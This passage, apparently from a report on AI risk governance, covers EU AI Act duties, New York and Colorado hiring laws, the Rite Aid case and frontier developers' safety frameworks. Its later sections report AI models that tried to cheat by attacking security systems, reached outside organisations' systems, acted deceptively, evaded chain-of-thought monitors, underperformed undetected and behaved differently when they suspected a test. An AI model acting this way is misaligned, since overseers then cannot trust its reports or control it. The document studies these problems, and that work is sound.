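- how long and how often it will use it
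- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific harm they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

Suppose a city council wants to use the ranking program to hire school cleaners. It might discover two facts that would not appear in the provider's files: most of its applicants are women returning to work, a group that hardly appeared in the provider's test data, and the one official who reviews rejections has two minutes for each.

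However, the duty falls only on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that score people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do the assessment, even if it hires far more people than the council. It still has to assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works, and it may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR.

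The council must send its results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form, which the Commission's AI Office has to develop. It must also register its use of the program in a public EU database and include a summary of the findings, whereas a Canadian department has to publish its whole assessment. The council has to describe the harm and how it would respond, but Article 27 itself does not forbid it to proceed if the harm looks severe.

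*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so a national government could require stricter scrutiny before its own agencies use a system. The paper contrasts this with providers' duties, which are the same throughout the EU so that products can cross borders freely.

### Monitoring and incident reports

After launch, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on how its system performs, following a written plan. One reason, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, is that some systems continue to learn in use. The provider depends on its customers for much of the data. In the hiring example, the provider could compare shortlisting rates only because employers shared the results and someone had recorded parental leave.

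The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for the monitoring plan. In 2026, legislators replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. Duties for providers of hiring software start three months after that deadline.

The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the time limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

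| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk of the incident and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. If the discrimination counted as a serious incident, the company in the example therefore couldn't retrain its program before reporting it.

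Discrimination by an AI system would probably count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. But companies may find discrimination harder to recognise than a death, because it shows up as a difference between two percentages, which becomes a breach only when it is large enough. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious and doubts that people will apply the threshold uniformly.

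The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that lets authorities notice harmful patterns. This could work well for hiring software, where an employer that has rejected 20 applicants who are parents may see nothing unusual, but an authority with similar reports from 15 employers would notice the pattern.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

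The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. It also added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

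The legislators said they changed the date mainly because the technical standards and official guidance that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check compliance. They concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs more than could be justified.

#### The state of the standards

European standards are voluntary, but a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has formally recognised for the purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, for standards on high-risk AI. According to the Commission, the two bodies missed the August 2025 deadline.

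In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to develop standards faster. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if a draft does well in its public enquiry, they will publish it without the usual formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but companies may build their procedures around a first edition with known, uncorrected faults.

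CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard that covers how a provider organises its work, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published in support of the Act. It has counted as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard for Article 9, *AI Risk Management*, was still a draft that autumn, as was CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging.

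The finished risk management standard will resolve only some of the companies' questions. The draft lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable. If the final version does the same, a provider that was unsure in August 2026 whether 1 in 100 is good enough will still be unsure in December 2027.

#### For and against the delay

Legislators had strong practical reasons to postpone by the time they voted. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* reported the lawyer Joerg Heidrich's view that companies could not realistically have met the August 2026 deadline. Providers would have had to guess what authorities wanted, and some countries had not yet named an authority. Large companies can pay lawyers to help with this, but small ones may leave the market. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports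 that banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the extra time.

However, the delay leaves the people these duties protect without that protection for 16 months. Discrimination and data protection law still applies to a biased hiring program in the meantime, but an applicant who suspects bias is less likely to prove it if the developer never had to test for it or keep a record. A willing company could also have begun without the missing standards, using Article 9, which is two pages long, and Guide 51 and ISO/IEC 23894, which already existed.

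The delay also has a lasting effect, because a system that goes on the market before the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The amended law extends this exemption to every later copy of the same type and model. A company that launches its ranking program in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years without a risk management system. The company also has a reason not to improve the program, because retraining it to remove bias might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline to comply, 2 August 2030.

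Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects from the opposite direction. Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", since the EU has delayed the rules without fixing them. Supporters of strict regulation can at least agree that the delay solves little. If the duties are sound, people go without their protection for more than a year, and if they are too heavy, they will be just as heavy in December 2027.

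The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies now know when the duties begin, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

The Act's articles on reporting incidents and removing dangerous systems have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and *Article 79*. But the rule that makes hiring software high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, according to the same site's *Article 6*, so the reporting duty covers hardly anyone yet.

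### New York City's hiring audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" on applicants for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines range from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

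The audit is much narrower than a risk assessment under Article 9. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a program shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75. US agencies that enforce employment law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although anyone suing under other laws could use that ratio as evidence.

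The audit also leaves out age and disability, and it would probably have missed the problem with parental leave. In the invented case above, only 400 of 8,400 applicants had taken leave. Even if all of them were women, their lower rate would have lowered the average for women only slightly.

#### 391 employers, 18 audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues measured compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

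These figures don't mean that 373 employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether its tool meets this definition. An employer that uses a ranking program but has a recruiter glance at the results can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to record that conclusion or tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

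This discretion also biases which audits are published. An employer with a bad result has a reason to reconsider whether its tool is covered, so the published ratios are a poor guide to hiring software in general.

#### The state comptroller's findings

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the city enforced the law and published the results in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in its first two years of enforcement. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

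Complaints were unlikely to work well here because applicants who get no notice don't know that a program ranked them. Similarly, people in the Dutch SyRI case didn't know that a report about them existed.

The New York record is evidence against laws that let companies decide in private whether they are covered and rely on victims to report violations. The EU has avoided part of this problem by requiring a provider that declares its system not high-risk to document and register the decision, so authorities at least know whom to check. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, far above New York's. But EU authorities will also have to look for violations themselves, and a provider that never considers whether its product is on the list of high-risk uses will not appear in the database.

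### Colorado's retreat

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, similar in outline to the EU's. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and insurance. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year. The law cited NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for these programmes, which would have given two voluntary methods legal weight.

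Colorado's law was due to start in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, technology companies objected to its cost, and in August 2025 the legislature delayed it until 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law that begins on 1 January 2027. The new law no longer requires risk management programmes or annual impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision, explain an unfavourable result, and give them a chance to correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

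These rights could help an applicant whom the ranking program rejected because it misread a date, but they help less with bias that nobody can see in a single case. The 12-point gap in the example appeared only when the company compared thousands of applicants, and the new law doesn't require anyone in Colorado to make that comparison.

### How an authority removes one system

The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the EU procedure for removing a single product. The procedure begins when a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. EU product law defines such a risk as one beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's purpose, so the authority applies its own idea of acceptable risk as well as the provider's.

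The authority evaluates whether the system meets all the requirements of the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority provisionally bans the product in that country. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take appropriate steps too. For a prohibited practice, the period for objections is 30 days.

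Suppose the German authority receives complaints about the ranking program in 2028 and asks for the risk file. It finds that the provider never tested for parental leave, and orders a correction. The provider sends a revised manual but doesn't change the program. Germany can then take the program off the German market. Unless another country or the Commission objects, the program will be removed from the whole EU market, even though only one authority examined it.

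Article 82 lets an authority demand further measures for a system that meets all the requirements but still presents a risk, so a risk file is only a partial defence.

These powers will have little effect on hiring software before December 2027. An authority can already open a case, but it would be checking the software against high-risk requirements that don't yet apply.

#### Rite Aid

The United States has no equivalent of Article 9, but it provides the clearest example of a regulator stopping a company from using AI because the company had failed to assess the risk. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of past shoplifting. When the software reported a match, employees might follow the customer, search them or call the police.

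The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in December 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, it generated more than 900 alerts for one person in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Staff in one shop searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. False alerts were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

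Most of the FTC's complaint was about missing risk management. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not consider the harm a wrong match could do or test the system's accuracy before using it. It filled the database with blurry images, gave its staff little training, and did not track how often the alerts were wrong. Nearly every alleged failure corresponds to a step in Article 9 or a deployer's duty, although the FTC relied only on a general law against unfair business practices.

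Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that barred it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it later used a similar system, it would need a programme to test and monitor the system, and would have to stop using it if it couldn't control the risks. The company disputed the allegations and said it had only piloted the technology in a limited number of shops and had stopped more than three years earlier.

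Unlike an EU ban or a withdrawal under Article 79, the order covered one company's use of a whole technology, while other retailers could continue to scan their customers' faces. The FTC acted years after the searches, and Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, less than halfway through the five years.

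## 2023 to 2026: tests and thresholds for the most capable models

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act and New York City's audits start from a known use, but a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to list. Ziosi and colleagues point out that its abilities also depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other software they connect it to.

Developers of the most capable models therefore assess abilities instead of uses. They choose a few kinds of catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and work out which abilities would let a model contribute to one. The capability threshold is the lowest level of ability that would be enough. A developer can release a model below the threshold without knowing what every customer will do with it, but if the model is above the threshold, the developer has to show that safeguards will keep the ability from doing harm.

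This approach leaves out most of the harms that other assessments cover. For example, a general-purpose model that gave mothers lower scores whenever an employer used it to assess CVs would be below every threshold.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described policies in which a developer sets thresholds in advance, commits to safeguards for each, and prepares to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR later counted twelve developers with these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All of the policies were initially voluntary.

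### How GPT-6 Astra went through OpenAI's framework

In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached the company's highest threshold. OpenAI published an account of each stage, which shows how a framework works from start to finish.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, since it could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

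The threat in Astra's case was an attack on well-protected computer systems, by a criminal using the model or by the model acting without authorisation. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

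On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, scores unknown risks as low.

Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit known flaws. Because a model's training data may include published flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published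 on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached Critical.

#### The safeguards

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests even when users disguised them. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may alert the company, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI added separate programs that look for abuse across a user's conversations.

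The company tested whether the model would break rules without a malicious user. It gave the model extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. As with the paired CVs, the number of tests matters, because the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent after 100 tests without a failure.

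OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its internal monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

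#### The decision to release

OpenAI decided that these measures were enough and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits also block some legitimate work on finding and repairing flaws.

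The framework set the capability threshold in advance but not the acceptance criterion. The developer of the ranking program in the earlier example promised a failure rate below 1 in 100 before it ran any tests. OpenAI promised no minimum refusal rate for Astra, so nobody can say whether 91.5 percent was a pass or whether 80 percent would have been. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected before Astra existed that the framework does not say how confident the company must be in its safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The Michael Dukakis Institute notes that OpenAI set the Critical threshold, designed the scale and does the assessment itself.

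OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision after advice from an internal safety group. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for these assessments in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

To the company's credit, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because Astra has more control over the reasoning it writes down. When testers instructed Astra to underperform, the monitors did not detect it.

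### What would make each developer stop

In 2023, OpenAI said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. In April 2025 it began to allow the release of high-risk models with safeguards, according to Fortune (2025), and in 2026 it released a Critical one. Part of this change is in how OpenAI measures risk. The old levels described the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new ones describe what the model can do without them, so a Critical model with excellent safeguards might once have been rated medium. But the new framework does not rate the remaining risk, which makes it difficult to tell how much stricter the old one was.

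Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from AI research and misaligned models. It sets "critical capability levels" and, since April 2026, lower levels for some risks that are significant but less severe. The company also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to get a warning before a model crosses a critical level between assessments. After an alert, staff analyse the model and prepare a response. If they conclude the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold.

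Google DeepMind can proceed with a model that reaches a critical level only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse, the safeguards on users' access must meet this standard before an external release, but not before internal use or further training. Protection against theft of the model must be adequate in both cases. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, is positive about the lower levels but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

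Anthropic made the strictest promise and then withdrew it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

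The new policy commits Anthropic to delay development and release only for "highly capable" models, and only in two situations. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
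- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The commitments leave a large gap between these two situations. If Anthropic has one careful rival and one careless rival, both close behind, neither commitment applies. A model's ability to help make biological weapons also doesn't trigger a delay by itself, although Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against that. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

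| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability that can lead to a stop | High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A tracked or critical level in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research | For the commitments to delay, automated AI research |
| What the company holds back if safeguards fall short | At High, release; at Critical, development too | Release; further development if security is inadequate | Development and release, in the two situations above |
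| Effect of rivals | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards | Weak safeguards on similar public models count in favour of release | A close rival with weak safeguards can remove the duty to delay |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Internal governance bodies | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |

Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The argument is sound if its premises are true, but every developer can make it about its competitors and has a commercial reason to believe it. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring extra approval when a comparison with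 competitors is an important reason for going ahead. In those cases, the risk report must also be approved by Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

### The safety chapter of the EU code

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

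The chapter turns the steps of risk management into conditions for releasing a model. A developer first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each harm could happen. It then analyses each risk using tests of the model and other information, including incident records and expert opinion, and estimates the risk's probability and severity.

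The developer decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers it defined beforehand, mainly by capability. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails. It may proceed only if it finds every systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

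On paper the code's rule is firmer than Anthropic's own policy, because the duty not to proceed does not depend on which developer is ahead. But the developer still sets the tiers, chooses the margin and judges the result. A company could comply by setting a tier so high that its model never reaches it, though it would have to justify that tier in a report to the Commission's AI Office. That is the code's main advantage over a policy that the company answers for only to itself. The code also calls for independent outside testers, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

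#### The Commission's first cases

Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents and information from developers, test their models, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the high-risk duties. The Commission has also opened a channel for employees to report violations confidentially and set up a panel of 60 independent experts.

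The Commission's announcement of these powers, dated the day after they took effect, mentions no request to any particular developer. By 14 October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached the systems of outside organisations.

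It is unclear whether the Act covers such cases. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before a system goes on sale, so a developer could argue that the law doesn't cover a model still in the laboratory. But the code calls for signatories to manage risk throughout a model's development, and a test that goes wrong can do as much damage before the model goes on sale as after. If the exemption holds, European regulators will have power over a released model but very little before release, when OpenAI itself says a Critical model needs safeguards.

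### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risk, choose safeguards and use outside evaluators. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and its results.

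California's law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in a specified way, for instance by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much higher, at thousands of casualties. In May 2026, OpenAI also published the Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with the EU code and California's law. This framework uses thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

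Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which includes a company's failure to follow its own published framework.

SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and does not require a company to withhold a model because of a test result. A developer may release a model it considers dangerous if it describes the risk honestly and follows its own published framework. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

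TensorFeed, in an article for people who build AI agents, argues that this is still a real advance because a company can't edit a framework with a legal basis as freely as a voluntary one, which it can change the night before a launch. That overstates the protection, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise threshold exposes them to a fine far more than a sentence about "appropriate" safeguards does.

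### Which models developers held back

Developers held back several models in 2026. They based some of these decisions on test results, but no test or rule required the others.

In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic restricted the model because of test results, but its policy did not require this, as none of the policy's thresholds concerns hacking. In June the company put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker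 model.

OpenAI's pauses over the summer had different causes. In July it suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff using it saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It then paused some training for two weeks after one of the incidents with outside systems, which had not involved Astra. The finding that Astra might be Critical came separately, and the company kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. It also moved resources towards safety, Heath reported (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

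A test result more clearly led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI counts alignment among the safeguards for a Critical model, so its framework arguably required it to stop. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

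Anthropic's latest delay was largely discretionary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no incident had prompted this. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei lists the measures as voluntary steps towards principles that he wants in legislation. However, Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy earlier that month, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

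| Model | What the company held back | What prompted it | Did its own framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | General release | Tests of hacking ability | No |
| OpenAI's model for long tasks, July | Internal access | Failures in use that tests had missed | No capability threshold was involved |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | Some training and internal work | An incident with another model, then tests | Partly, because Critical covers development |
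| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Alignment tests | Arguably |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Start of training, for at least six weeks | The company's judgment | No |

The table partly supports both sides of the argument about voluntary frameworks. Companies did give up revenue and time, sometimes more than their rules required. But companies that can choose to stop early can also choose when to resume. Most of these stops lasted weeks, and a stop can delay dangerous abilities by less than its own length. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone such abilities by a median of two or three days.

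### Models that suspect a test

Most of these decisions depend on tests, and the newest models often suspect they are taking one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before release, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

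A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In a hypothetical case, a model breaks rules in 10 percent of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 percent of tests, testers will see it break rules in 0.4 percent of them. If it suspects nothing in ordinary use, customers will see a rate of 10 percent, which is 25 times higher. The 96 percent figure alone is not enough to tell whether this happens. Test results would be accurate if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, or if it behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test.

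The problem affects some findings more than others. A model that breaks into a hardened system has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the exercise, so OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is Critical is fairly reliable. Failures and good behaviour are harder to interpret. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge may lack the knowledge or may be hiding it, and Astra's clean record in the cheating tests could reflect either better values or better guesses about what the testers wanted. Decisions to release a model depend mostly on these harder-to-interpret results.

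Developers reply that tests are only one part of the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument on several separate claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that evidence from earlier models and from training processes the company deliberately made adversarial suggests severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and restricted access would probably limit the harm if those two claims were wrong. The report lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than Anthropic believes.

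Combining evidence helps most when the pieces can't all fail for the same reason. Restricted access is a good addition because it works whether or not the model suspects a test. Records of ordinary use also help. OpenAI re-created more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work, which should look less artificial than a purpose-built test, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour from Astra as from Sol. Monitoring written reasoning adds less support, because a model that can recognise a test may also be able to control what it writes, as OpenAI found when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors.

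Operators of nuclear plants have to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of ability. A nuclear engineer can use decades of records about valves and pumps of the same type, but the developer of a new model has to rely largely on evidence from its less capable predecessors.

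## 2020 to 2026: tools from public bodies, universities and civil society

Developers run most of the tests used to decide whether a model goes on sale. Since 2020, governments, universities and nonprofits have built their own tools, partly to do work that developers do badly or have reason to neglect. A company may know little about the harm that products similar to its own have caused elsewhere, and it can test only for hazards it has thought of. It also gains no sales by consulting people who will never be its customers, such as job applicants.

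### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The company in the Article 9 example sold a program that penalised parental leave because nobody had put that hazard in its risk register. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere maintain a free database, the AI Risk Repository, that can help assessors notice such gaps.

To compile *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases for existing classifications of AI risk and chose among them by rules set beforehand. They then asked the chosen documents' authors what else to include, and checked the documents' reference lists and later papers that cited them. They copied the risks from the first 43 documents into the database, each with quotations and page numbers. By March 2026 the database held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, according to Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in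 *The AI risk repository*.

Users can filter the risks by cause or by subject, using the categories in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The subject classification has seven domains, including misinformation, privacy and security, and discrimination and toxicity, divided into 24 subdomains. The parental leave error would probably count as unintentional, caused by AI and arising after deployment, in the discrimination and toxicity domain.

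The repository is most useful for checking other lists. Slattery and colleagues found that the 65 documents it then covered mentioned an average of only 8 of the 24 subdomains each, and none mentioned more than 19. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63 percent of the documents. Only 17 percent covered AI that works less well for some groups than for others, and 5 percent covered risks from several AI systems interacting. An assessor who relied on a single published framework would therefore probably miss most of the subdomains.

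The counts show how often people have written about a risk, not how likely or severe it is. If ten documents describe the same harm, it can enter the database ten times. The entries are also general, so they could lead the company to ask which groups its program treats worse, but somebody would still have to think of parents as one of those groups.

### Records of past harm

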